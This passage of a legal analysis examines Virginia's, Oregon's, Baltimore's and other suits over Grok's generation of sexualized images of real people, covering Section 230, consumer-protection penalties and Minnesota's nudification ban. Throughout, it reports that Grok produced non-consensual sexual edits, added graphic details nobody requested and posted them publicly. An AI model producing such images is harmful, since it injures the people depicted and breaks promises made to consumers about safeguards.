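The states can safely use the estimate to show scale, because their argument that Grok's safeguards were inadequate would be much the same with 1.8 million images as with three million. In January, when attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI, the North Carolina Department of Justice quoted the lower *Times* figure. Both figures are far larger than the counts for earlier collections of such material. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, though a video takes more work to make than an edited picture.

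Jones and Rayfield overstate what the estimate shows if they are using it to support their claim, reported by The Record, that millions of people were victimized. Users often make many images of the same person, and some of the three million may not show a real person.

The study is weaker evidence of what the company knew. CCDH published it two weeks after the period it covers, so it cannot have warned anyone at X in December. It can show that the images were numerous and public, on an account that the company ran. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in X's history. Bier did not mention the images, and could have noticed the surge without knowing what caused it. Oregon has more direct evidence of knowledge in the companies' own CyberTipline reports.

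The figure is least useful for counting violations, because CCDH's total covers images worldwide and CCDH did not record which ones involved Virginians or whether anyone had consented. Three million violations would come to $7.5 billion at Virginia's maximum of $2,500 each. A court that set penalties by the number of false statements or misled consumers would not need a count of images. If Virginia wanted penalties for each image, X's records of who asked Grok for what would be much better evidence, and the state can demand them in the lawsuit.

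## Whether the maker of an image tool answers for what users make

Harper's third objection is that the blame lies with users, who chose the photographs and typed the requests. On this view, suing SpaceX over Grok's images is like suing Adobe over a picture that somebody made in Photoshop. X's safety team took a similar line on the day of the filings, saying that people who tried to make such images did so "by deliberately violating our Terms of Service", according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). SpaceXSI wants the authorities to prosecute those users, as So (2026) reported in *Virginia, Oregon attorneys general lodge suits over Grok images*.

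The Photoshop comparison fits some uses of Grok, but it is a poor fit for the @grok account on X, where most of the trouble began. It also doesn't address the claim that the company misled the public.

### How far Grok resembles Photoshop

Someone using Photoshop's traditional tools to turn a photograph of a colleague into a fake nude has to find or paint a body and blend it in by hand. A Grok user types a short sentence, and the company's model draws the picture. Grok can return up to four images in three to five seconds, according to Baltimore's complaint in its own lawsuit, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026).

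Grok also fills in details the user didn't specify, so a user can get nudity without meaning to, which doesn't happen with Photoshop's brushes. Baltimore cites a reporter at The Verge who tried the Spicy setting in August 2025 and got topless videos of a famous singer without asking for nudity.

Adobe generally cannot see what people do with Photoshop on their own computers, but every request to Grok goes through its maker's servers, so the company can refuse it before any picture exists. Adobe's own conduct also somewhat helps the states' case. Adobe has blocked Photoshop from opening many scans of banknotes for about twenty years, and Photoshop's newer AI features, which run on Adobe's servers, reject many sexual requests. By contrast, Reuters found in February that Grok kept making sexualized images even when users warned that the people in them did not consent, as Claims Journal noted.

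Unlike Adobe, the company behind Grok also publishes some of what its users make. When a user tags @grok under a photograph, Grok posts the result in a public reply from an account the company runs. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a South Carolina woman who says she posted a fully clothed photo of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had posted a sexualized version of it. The standalone app is closer to Photoshop in this respect, because the user decides whether to share the picture. Another plaintiff in the same case alleges that her father used Grok to alter images of her as a minor, and those images never appeared on X.

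Marketing separates Grok from Photoshop less clearly than the states suggest. Adobe sells Photoshop as a general picture editor, whereas xAI advertised Grok from the outset as willing to "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) quotes that line from Virginia's complaint. An xAI employee said that Grok Imagine could "do nudity", according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). But a company can sell sexual images of invented people, or of adults who consent, without inviting users to undress strangers in pictures. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini comes closer to promoting edits of real people, though he had clearly consented to it.

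In a 1984 copyright case, the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders that some customers used to copy programs illegally, because the recorders had many lawful uses. In 2005 it held that a company that promotes its product as a means of infringing copyright can be liable when its customers infringe. These rulings do not govern consumer-protection suits, but they show that American law does not automatically excuse toolmakers for what users do.

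A better comparison for @grok might be a photo retoucher who takes orders from strangers and hangs the results in the shop window. If a customer ordered a fake nude of a neighbor, both the customer and the retoucher would deserve blame. The app is more like a retoucher who hands over the print in an envelope. In either case, the customer's guilt doesn't settle whether the retoucher is also at fault.

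### Three routes to liability

A state can try to hold a company responsible for the images users make, for the design of its product, or for what it told consumers. Harper's objection treats the two suits as if they were about the images.

| Route | What a state must prove | Where the two suits rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| The content itself | A particular image is unlawful, and the company made or published it with whatever knowledge the law requires | Neither suit brings this as a separate claim; the images serve as evidence |
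| The product's design | The company released a product with foreseeable dangers and without reasonable protections, in a way that breaks the consumer-protection statute | Missing safeguards, the system prompt and Spicy mode in both; Oregon's claim of unconscionable practices |
| Misleading consumers | The company said something false or misleading to consumers, or hid an important fact from them | Promises about safeguards in both; Oregon's claim about undisclosed risks |

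Some of the states' language sounds like the first route. According to Stanciuc, Rayfield said that SpaceX had allowed Grok and X to "create, host, and share" dangerous content. But a consumer-protection statute does not penalize an image as such. Private plaintiffs in one class action have gone further by accusing xAI of producing CSAM. They are suing under Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of such material seek damages.

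In an ordinary lawsuit over a dangerous product, the injured person tries to show that a safer design was available. Virginia and Oregon have reasonable evidence of that, since they say other developers block sexualized images. When a coalition of consumer groups first complained about Grok Imagine in August 2025, its standalone app also included "friction" for anyone using real photographs, according to the Consumer Federation of America. If xAI later removed that friction, it would have trouble arguing that no safer design was available.

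A claim about a product's design is hard to fit into a consumer-protection statute. Virginia's act lists the practices it forbids, and its catch-all clause covers deception and misrepresentation, not unfairness in general. So Virginia will probably have to use Grok's design mainly as proof that the company's assurances were false. Oregon has more room to make such a claim because its statute forbids "unconscionable tactics", such as knowingly taking advantage of a customer's ignorance. That could describe X users who didn't know what Grok might do with their photographs. It fits less well for a woman who never used X but appeared in a picture someone else had posted. Minnesota has avoided the problem by passing a law against "nudification" tools themselves, and the company is challenging that law in court.

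The Photoshop analogy helps SpaceX least against the third route, Virginia's charge that the companies misrepresented their safeguards. That charge can be true even if users are to blame for every image. If Adobe promised customers that nobody could use Photoshop to make a fake nude, and people easily could, a state could sue Adobe over the promise without having to show that Adobe made any of the pictures.

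The weakness of this route is that it limits the states to what the companies said or failed to disclose. It also treats the victims oddly. Virginia claims, as quoted by OPB, that the safeguards were supposed to protect consumers "from exposure" to harmful images. On that wording, the injured consumer is the X user who came across the pictures, whether or not that user was in one.

### How the count of violations changes the penalty

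At Virginia's maximum of $2,500 per violation, the total penalty could range from thousands to billions of dollars. The violation counts below are illustrations, not findings or anything Virginia has requested.

| If each violation is | Number assumed | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | 12 | $30,000 |
| A non-consensual sexualized image of a Virginian | 10,000 | $25 million |
| A Virginian with an X account whom the company misled | 2.7 million | $6.75 billion |

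The first two numbers are arbitrary. The third comes from a method the City of Baltimore used to estimate its number of X users, which assumes that residents use X at the national rate. X has about 104 million users among 340 million Americans, so at that rate Virginia's 8.8 million residents would include 2.7 million users. That is consistent with Jones's reference to "millions" of account holders.

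Counting by image comes closest to Harper's fear, because the company would pay more each time a user made another picture. Counting by statement bases the penalty on what the company itself said, but the maximum of $30,000 would be a very small sum for SpaceX. Counting by account holder gives by far the largest total, but Virginia would have to persuade the court that millions of people were misled by assurances that many of them never read.

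In a similar case, Meta told a court in July that the demands of the state attorneys general suing it over social media addiction would total more than $1.4 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). That figure is Meta's own reading of the demands, and the company had reason to make them look absurd. A judge can also set a penalty well below the maximum.

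### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 is the federal law most likely to support Harper's position in court. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". It also overrides inconsistent state laws, so SpaceX can invoke it in state courts in Richmond and Portland as well as in federal court.

The law is straightforward when users upload the material. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces a ruling that Section 230 barred a claim against X over pornography that users had posted. If someone made a fake nude with another company's software and posted it on X, X would have a strong defense against a claim that treated X as the publisher.

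Grok's images are a harder case because the statute covers information provided by "another" information content provider, which it defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. One picture can therefore have two providers. If Grok's developer is partly responsible for creating an image, it cannot claim that the image came entirely from someone else, even though a user asked for it.

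SpaceX could answer that Grok is a neutral tool, because the user supplies the photograph, the idea and the instruction to undress somebody, and Grok processes the request like any other edit. In a 2008 case about the website Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Oregon and eight other western states, held that a site loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A site does not lose protection merely by offering tools that people can use for good or ill. The company could add that Grok's output is derived from material other people created, and that courts have protected search engines that rearrange such material.

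The reply is that Grok supplied the unlawful part of the picture. The original photograph showed a clothed woman, the user contributed a few words, and the company's model drew the naked body. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, when he said that AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and is not protected. His remark is a bad sign for the company, though it is not a ruling.

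The states have the better argument about images that Grok altered after a short request, especially where Grok added sexual details nobody asked for. SpaceX would have a stronger argument if the user had described the whole picture at length, or had uploaded a finished fake and asked for a trivial change.

X Corp. could also argue that the images on its site came from "another" provider, because it is a separate corporation from its sister company SpaceXSI, which develops Grok. SpaceXSI cannot make this argument. Baltimore tried to counter it in advance by alleging that the companies acted "jointly and in concert". The same question will arise in Virginia and Oregon, which also sued both companies.

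How much this matters depends on which legal claim a state brings. Section 230 should not normally protect a company from claims about its promises, because those promises are the company's own speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied this distinction to Yolo, an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask bullies. The court allowed claims about the broken promise to continue but dismissed claims about the app's design.

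Section 230 can still bar deception claims. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action on that ground, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs, who may rewrite their claims, had accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe when it was full of scam apps. The ruling should worry Virginia, because X's "zero tolerance" policy is also a general assurance about what people will find on a service. But the cases differ because Grok itself made the images, while scammers made the apps in Google's store.

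The closest ruling in Virginia favors the state. Insurance Journal reported that the Richmond judge who let Virginia's TikTok case continue in October 2025 also held that Section 230 did not bar it. That case alleges that TikTok designed its app to be addictive for teenagers, so it involves design as well as deception. The ruling does not bind a different judge in the Grok case, but that judge could follow it.

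### The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 2026

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. The difference determines when a company can appeal. A party in federal court usually has to wait until the case ends, but it can appeal certain orders denying immunity from suit earlier, because a defendant who has gone through a trial has already lost the right to avoid one. The standard example is qualified immunity, which protects government officials from many lawsuits.

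Meta wanted the same exception after a lower court refused to dismiss several claims against it on Section 230 grounds. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Nguyen (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that rejected the argument and dismissed the appeals. Meta can still use Section 230 to defend against the claims, but if a trial judge rejects that defense, Meta cannot immediately appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

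The decision angered people who see early dismissal as the main benefit of Section 230. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230 stories*, argue that websites will remove lawful posts to avoid years of litigation, even if they would win. They point out that Congress wrote "No cause of action may be brought", which does sound like it bars lawsuits as well as damages. The digital rights group EFF also thinks the ruling contradicts the statute's text and the court's own earlier decisions. These objections are reasonable. A small website could go bankrupt while proving that it was right, though SpaceX is in less danger of that.

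Masnick and Beadon say the purpose of Section 230 is to place liability on the creator of content instead of the service that hosts or distributes it. This part of their argument also works against the company, because it arguably both creates and distributes Grok's pictures.

The ruling does not bind either state court. On federal law, state judges must follow the US Supreme Court and their own state's higher courts, but they can treat a federal appeals court's decisions as merely persuasive. Virginia is in the Fourth Circuit, not the Ninth, and the Fourth Circuit described Section 230 in 2009 as an immunity from suit. The August decision also concerned the timing of federal appeals, for which Virginia and Oregon have their own rules in state court.

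The Ninth Circuit's ruling would matter more if SpaceX moved the Oregon case to federal court, but a federal defense such as Section 230 is not normally enough to do that. The ruling also left open whether Section 230 covers any particular kind of content. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), from a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, acknowledges that the court avoided the merits of the Section 230 arguments. A judge in Portland therefore could not use the ruling to decide whether Grok's images came from Grok or from its users.

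### Rulings on Grok's images so far

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects Grok's images. Rulings in private cases have mostly been about where plaintiffs must sue. X's terms have directed users to courts in northern Texas since November 2024, and xAI has tried to move cases there.

The company has had mixed results in disputes over where suits are heard. In July a federal judge in New York refused to delay the transfer to Texas of a woman's suit over nude pictures, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported that in September a federal judge in California refused to pause the proposed class action there or send it to Texas. Neither judge said much about who is responsible for the images.

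The two states should be able to avoid most of this dispute. xAI argued in California that three of the plaintiffs had clicked "Got it" on a notice about X's terms, KQED reported. An attorney general enforcing a state's own law did not agree to sue in Texas that way, so Virginia and Oregon may get a ruling on the substance sooner than some people who sued months before them.

### Baltimore and the claim of a new precedent

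Critics worry partly that the two suits would set a new precedent. Virginia and Oregon were the first states to sue over Grok's images, but Baltimore had already sued much the same companies on the same theory. A woman suing as Jane Doe had also treated Grok as a defective product in January, in *Class Action Complaint* (2026).

Baltimore sued on 24 March in the city's circuit court. Its single claim is that the companies engaged in unfair, abusive and deceptive trade practices, allegedly in eight ways. Several closely match allegations in the later suits: weak safeguards, false assurances, undisclosed risks and charging for features the company knew people were abusing. The city wants the maximum penalties and an order making the companies change Grok's design. Stempel reported for Reuters that the suit did not specify the fines.

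Baltimore prepared for the Photoshop argument. It calls Grok "the creator of these images, not merely a passive tool" and says its claims arise from the companies' own commercial conduct. Both statements would help it against a Section 230 defense. The city also has a legal advantage because the Maryland law behind its ordinance applies "whether or not any consumer in fact has been misled".

One piece of Baltimore's evidence looks weak. The city attributes to the companies a web page stating that Spicy mode strictly prohibits deepfakes and does not accept photographs of real people, but the site doesn't use xAI's own domain. The page would be a clear false promise if xAI wrote it, which the city will need to prove. If someone unconnected to xAI wrote it, Baltimore must rely on X's rules and xAI's acceptable-use policy, which are less specific about what Grok can do.

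The court in Baltimore's suit does not appear to have ruled on the theory, so the suit does not establish that it is sound. But the broader approach of suing a technology company under consumer-protection law has already succeeded at trial. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable under that state's law, according to MediaPost's *Virginia AG*. The Virginia Attorney General's Office says that claims about addictive design and failure to warn users in the multistate case against Meta survived an attempt to dismiss them in 2025. That case reached trial in August.

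Even a win for the two states might set little legal precedent, because neither state's courts have to follow the other's, and a settlement would bind only the parties. But an appeals court ruling that AI-generated images fall outside Section 230 could influence cases against every company that runs an image generator, including Adobe, whose AI features also create pictures from written requests. Such a ruling would not increase Adobe's legal risk from Photoshop's ordinary brushes.

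### The London case

British MP Jess Asato's lawsuit in London's High Court tests responsibility under privacy and data-protection law. She alleges that the way the company designed and trained Grok made the images of her possible. SpaceXSI's written defense is dated 29 October 2026. Reuters reported on it three weeks later, in Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

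SpaceXSI says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video of an assault. It argues that reasonable people would see the images it left online as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato could not reasonably expect privacy in them. This defense makes some sense in a privacy case, because such cases usually concern true information. But it seems to leave out much of the injury, since a woman can find a fake sexual picture of herself humiliating even when everyone knows it is fake. It would also help little in the Virginia and Oregon cases, where a promise to block such pictures could be false however implausible they looked.

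The data-protection argument is closer to the Photoshop analogy. SpaceXSI says it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". British law places the main duties on whoever decides why and how to use someone's personal data, so the company has a reason to stress the users' choices. But the users did not decide how Grok would process a photograph or what it would add. A court could find that the users and the company each made some of the important decisions.

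Asato accuses the company of wanting "to have it both ways". She says it admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, took images from across the internet and published the results from an account it controls, yet claims to be a bystander. She wants the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. SpaceXSI says she is not entitled to that.

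The case has not reached trial, and an English judgment would not bind an American court. SpaceXSI's defense could be more useful to Virginia and Oregon than a judgment. The list of admissions is Asato's summary, and the company might describe them differently. But if SpaceXSI has acknowledged in London that its system added graphic details to users' requests, the states' lawyers could cite that as evidence that the company was responsible "in part" for creating the images, which would undermine its protection under Section 230.

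## The free speech objection and the Minnesota court case

Harper also worries that the two lawsuits will restrict lawful speech, and cites Minnesota as the precedent. Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, the first in the country, took effect on 1 August 2026. xAI sued to overturn it, and in October a federal appeals court blocked enforcement while the company appeals. No court has yet decided whether the ban is constitutional.

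The Minnesota case has little bearing on most of what Virginia and Oregon want, because a state can penalize a false promise about images without banning the images. It becomes relevant if either state wins an order specifying which images Grok must refuse to make.

### What Minnesota's law forbids

The law applies to companies, not their users. It bars any "website, application, software, program" or other service from letting people generate images of a real person's intimate parts, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt to block Minnesota's* (2026). The person must be identifiable, and the new picture must show an intimate part that the original did not. The picture must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person depicted.

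Minnesota's law defines intimate parts as "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast". Including the inner thigh makes the ban much broader than the intimate-image laws of Virginia and Oregon. A picture that swaps somebody's trousers for a swimsuit can qualify, so the ban covers many bikini edits that those laws leave out. It applies even if nobody shares the picture and even if the person in it agreed. But it exempts work to which a "human creator" applies substantial technological or artistic skill, such as editing a photograph by hand.

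A company that breaks the law faces civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The state House passed the bill by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate by 65 to 0.

Three women had told legislators that a man they trusted turned their photographs into fake pornography. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, testified that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women. Someone in her position may not learn of the pictures for a long time, which is one reason to stop a tool from making them.

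Most other laws on sexual deepfakes penalize the people who use the tools, according to *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026). Texas holds the owners of websites and apps liable, but, unlike Minnesota, only if they either knew that the person had not consented or failed to remove the picture promptly when told about it.

### xAI's arguments and Minnesota's replies

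xAI sued on 27 July, calling the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". It did not contest Minnesota's interest in stopping people from distributing AI-generated nudes of others without their consent. The dispute is over how far the state may go to stop them. Attorney General Keith Ellison set out his side in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

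Ellison first argued that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because Grok Imagine is a tool and any speech belongs to its users. He added that xAI cannot claim to represent those users, because its own rules forbid them to nudify real people. This second argument holds for nudes, but not for milder pictures that the law covers and xAI wants users to be free to make.

Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar joining the University of Minnesota's law faculty, thinks it is unsettled whose rights are at stake. In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, he said they could be those of the technology company, the person who writes the request or the person who receives the picture. He guessed that courts would end up weighing all three, and that clear guidance would take years.

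Ellison's argument that Grok only helps users create their own content would be awkward for Virginia and Oregon, because it would strengthen SpaceX's claim to protection under Section 230. But the more xAI presents the pictures as its own expression, the weaker that claim becomes.

The next dispute is over how strictly a court should examine the law. When a law restricts speech because of its content, judges apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the state to show a compelling interest and prove that no less restrictive measure would work as well. If the law is neutral about content, they apply the more lenient "intermediate scrutiny", which requires the law to serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Ellison asked for the more lenient test, arguing that the law regulates what software can do, regardless of the message a picture carries. He cited rulings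 that allowed restrictions on code for decrypting DVDs and for 3D-printing guns.

xAI probably has the better argument here, since nobody can tell whether a picture breaks the law without looking at which body parts it shows. Ellison also compared the ban to limits on nude dancing, which courts have upheld as measures against crime around the clubs. But the harm from a fake nude comes from what the picture shows. Losing this point would not doom the law, because some laws survive strict scrutiny.

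#### Shirtless men, shorts and swimmers

xAI's main objection is overbreadth, meaning that a rule restricts a substantial amount of lawful speech along with what it may forbid. The company argues that the definition of intimate parts would catch pictures of shirtless men, people in shorts and swimmers, who show nothing that people don't routinely show in public.

Ellison answered that the law protects people's choice of what to reveal. He argued that the ban covers an AI tool putting a fully clothed person in a Speedo, because that person didn't choose to be shown that way, but not a photograph of a competitive swimmer who chose to wear one. This is a sensible account of the harm. In giving it, Ellison conceded that the ban covers swimwear, though he added that Minnesota's supreme court could still read "intimate part" more narrowly.

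His better reply was that xAI had not shown the law to be overbroad. A company that challenges a whole law on this ground has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its valid ones, and xAI gave no figures for the lawful pictures it said were at risk. The law does not cover several of xAI's examples, including coloring pages and restored family photographs. By contrast, xAI reported sending more than 70,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline in 2026.

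Still, AI Forensics' count of underwear and bikini pictures suggests that the mild category is large. Some of the pictures showed invented people, whom the law does not cover. Others showed real people who had not consented, and a court might let a state protect them even from a bikini edit. xAI would need to know how many pictures remained after excluding both groups.

#### Satire, journalism and art

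xAI also complained that the law makes no exception for pictures of political, journalistic, artistic, scientific or medical value. One of its examples was a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman.

Ellison gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. He said that the law exempts all parody and satire because it covers only pictures realistic enough to believe. But he also said that the strongman picture would be acceptable if somebody made it without an automatic tool, such as in Photoshop, which implies that Grok would not be allowed to make it. The second answer seems closer to the text. The law's test is whether a viewer would believe that the chest is the politician's, and a viewer could believe that while recognizing the scene as a joke. Kosseff also read the law as applying to satire and parody, even of public officials.

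#### Consent

The ban covers pictures that the person in them agreed to, even those people make of themselves. Ellison replied that an adult who wants a nude photograph can simply take one. His reply works for people who want nudes, but not for a clothing shop whose virtual fitting room shows customers in swimwear they are considering. Kosseff thought the lack of a consent exception was probably xAI's most important point, because it sets Minnesota's law apart from many others on non-consensual images.

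#### Liability without knowledge

The law has no safe harbor for a company that tries in good faith to block these pictures. Kosseff described this as "basically strict liability", meaning that a provider could owe up to $500,000 for an image it did not know about and had tried to prevent. xAI calculated that 100,000 images could cost it $50 billion. That figure assumes the maximum penalty for every image, which a court might never impose. Under Virginia's maximum of $2,500 per violation, the same number of images could cost $250 million if a court counted each image as a violation.

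Ellison replied that xAI clearly knows how to identify and count illegal uses of Grok, yet has failed to stop them. That criticism of xAI is fair, but it does little to defend the law, which would also penalize a company that didn't know what a user was doing. In 1959 the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The justices reasoned that booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, so customers would lose access to lawful books too. An AI company could likewise refuse any edit that came close to being illegal.

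#### Other ways to stop the images

xAI argued that Minnesota could rely on its existing deepfake law and on the federal Take It Down Act. Ellison replied that both help only after somebody has found the picture, and that more than half of victims do not know who made it. He compared the existing laws to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

That is a persuasive reason to regulate the tools, but it does not explain why the law had to include inner thighs or could not exempt customers who ask to see themselves in swimwear. A narrower ban on the same tools might stop nearly all the nudes.

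Overall, Kosseff thought xAI had strong arguments, but he did not expect it to win easily. He noted that a court had blocked much of a California law on election deepfakes, but said Minnesota probably had a stronger case than California because political speech gets more protection than AI-generated intimate images. He also said nobody disputes a state's power to regulate intimate images of children.

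### How the courts have ruled so far

Judge Donovan Frank of the federal district court in Minnesota refused three times to block the law. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, then blocked it.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | District court | Refused a temporary restraining order | xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law |
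| 4 September | District court | Refused a preliminary injunction | xAI had delayed and had not shown irreparable harm; the balance of harms favored the state |
| Reported 9 September | District court | Refused an injunction during the appeal | The same delay and lack of irreparable harm |
| 2 October | Eighth Circuit | Granted an injunction during the appeal | The court gave none |

A preliminary injunction blocks enforcement of a law while a case is decided. To get one, a company normally has to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money awarded later could not repair. xAI asked for emergency relief only three days before the law took effect, which Frank (2026), in *Order*, took as a sign that the harm was not immediate. He was blunter in September, saying he had no doubt that xAI would have acted sooner if it "genuinely feared irreparable harm" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's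 Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026).

Ellison had given him a comparison with Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which was due to start on the same day. The ban's challengers had all sued by 3 June and got a ruling before it took effect.

By September xAI had also changed Grok for users in Minnesota. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI told the court it had disabled nudification there and that Grok was moderating over 10% more image-editing requests from the state's users. Frank considered these changes in deciding that the company did not need emergency help. The 10% figure alone doesn't show whether Grok was just refusing more nudes, as the legislature wanted, or also refusing lawful edits because xAI feared a fine.

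Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. But he found "without hesitation" that the balance of equities weighed heavily in Minnesota's favor, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Within days, he also declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*).

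On appeal, xAI disputed the finding of delay and said that Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The Eighth Circuit granted the injunction in one sentence.

The order is a good sign for xAI. Courts usually consider a party's chance of winning before they grant this kind of relief, so the judges probably thought the company had at least a serious argument. They also can't have considered a three-month delay too long. In February the same court refused to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, partly because the state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported.

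But the court gave no reasons, so nobody can tell which of xAI's arguments persuaded it. The judges may have worried about the law's effect on satire and swimwear images. Or they may have disagreed with Frank only about irreparable harm. States are generally immune from suits for damages in federal court, so xAI might never have recovered money it lost under an invalid law. Harper can fairly cite the order as a warning to states that want to ban image tools, but the court did not rule that such bans are unconstitutional.

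The order probably protects only xAI, so the ban may still apply to other companies that offer nudification tools. xAI's July motion asked Frank to bar enforcement only "against xAI", and in 2025 the Supreme Court told federal judges to limit such orders to the parties who sue. However, CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* and Reuters both described the law itself as on hold.

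The Eighth Circuit does not appear to have decided the appeal since October. Minnesota also asked Frank on 19 August to dismiss the whole case, according to the filings listed in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. That request was still pending when Frank refused the preliminary injunction.

### What carries over to Virginia and Oregon

Neither Virginia nor Oregon is enforcing a ban on a kind of image. Both states are also outside the Eighth Circuit, so a final ruling against Minnesota's ban would not bind the judges in Richmond or Portland.

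General laws about honest dealing can apply even to companies whose business is speech. In 1991 the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue two Minnesota newspapers that had published his name after promising not to. The Court held that the First Amendment did not excuse the newspapers from a general law about promises. Virginia makes a similar argument about broken promises.

How much protection the First Amendment gives depends on what a state is trying to restrict.

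| What the state restricts | First Amendment protection | Risk that a court order would be unconstitutional |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading statements that promote a product | None | Low |
| Sexual images of real children, including fakes | None for records of real abuse; courts have generally upheld bans on fakes of identifiable children | Low |
| Sexual images of wholly invented children | Protected unless obscene | Moderate, unless the order covers only obscene images |
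| Fake nudes of real adults who did not consent | Disputed, but courts have upheld carefully written laws | Moderate |
| Lawful sexualized images, such as those of invented or consenting adults | Usually protected unless obscene | High |

Ellison oversimplifies two of these categories in his brief. He says that AI-generated pornographic images of children have no protection, but the 1982 case he cites was about real children. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that images made without any real child are protected unless they are obscene. He also treats "revenge porn" as unprotected, citing a 2020 ruling by Minnesota's supreme court. That court upheld the state's revenge-porn law because it passed strict scrutiny, a test the law would not have needed to pass if such pictures had no protection.

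SpaceX could also dispute the claims over false statements by arguing that X's January promise about revealing clothing, made during a public controversy, was part of a public debate and not advertising. Nike made this argument after a Californian sued over its statements about conditions in its factories. California's supreme court rejected it in 2002, and the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the point. The argument would be harder to make about X's promise, which described how its own product would work. If a court accepted it, Virginia would probably have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

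Penalties for past deception therefore raise few free speech problems. An injunction could raise more, depending on what it required. A judge could order SpaceX to stop making false claims about Grok's safeguards, or to warn users about what Grok can do with their photographs. Either order would still let the company offer any lawful images, as long as it told the truth about them.

But X could stop deceiving consumers by deleting its promise about bikinis while keeping the feature, which would leave women whose photographs strangers edited no better off. The states appear to want more, since Duncan wrote in Oregon's announcement that they "seek significant new protections". To make Grok refuse bikini edits, a judge would need a reason beyond the broken promise, such as Oregon's claim that the practice is unconscionable. SpaceX could then repeat its objections from the Minnesota case and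 add that courts are especially wary of orders that forbid speech in advance.

An order against "sexualized" images would be harder to defend than Minnesota's statute, which at least lists the body parts it covers. An order limited to CSAM and fake nudes of people who had not consented would have a much better chance of surviving a free speech challenge.

Grok's changes in Minnesota also suggest that SpaceX could obey such an order in one state without changing Grok everywhere. This would limit the effect on lawful speech elsewhere, but it would protect Virginians less than a nationwide change would, because someone in Ohio could still use Grok to edit a photograph of a woman in Richmond.

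The First Amendment would not stop SpaceX from agreeing to a broad filter in a settlement, because it restrains governments, not private companies. Users who wanted lawful pictures would have little chance to object, and no judge would have to decide whether the state could have imposed the filter on its own.

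## SpaceX's denial that it neglects user safety

SpaceXSI responded on the day Virginia and Oregon sued. X's safety team posted its statement, and a spokesperson emailed it to *Newsweek*. According to Silverman, who reproduced the text, the company said that sexual content involving minors has "no place on X or in Grok", and that the same goes for explicit images of real people made without their consent. It also made three claims that outsiders can check, at least in part:

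- The people who tried to make such images broke its terms deliberately and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".
- When some of them found ways to misuse Grok Imagine "earlier this year", the company "acted promptly" to tighten its protections.
- Its classifiers screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every image afterwards.

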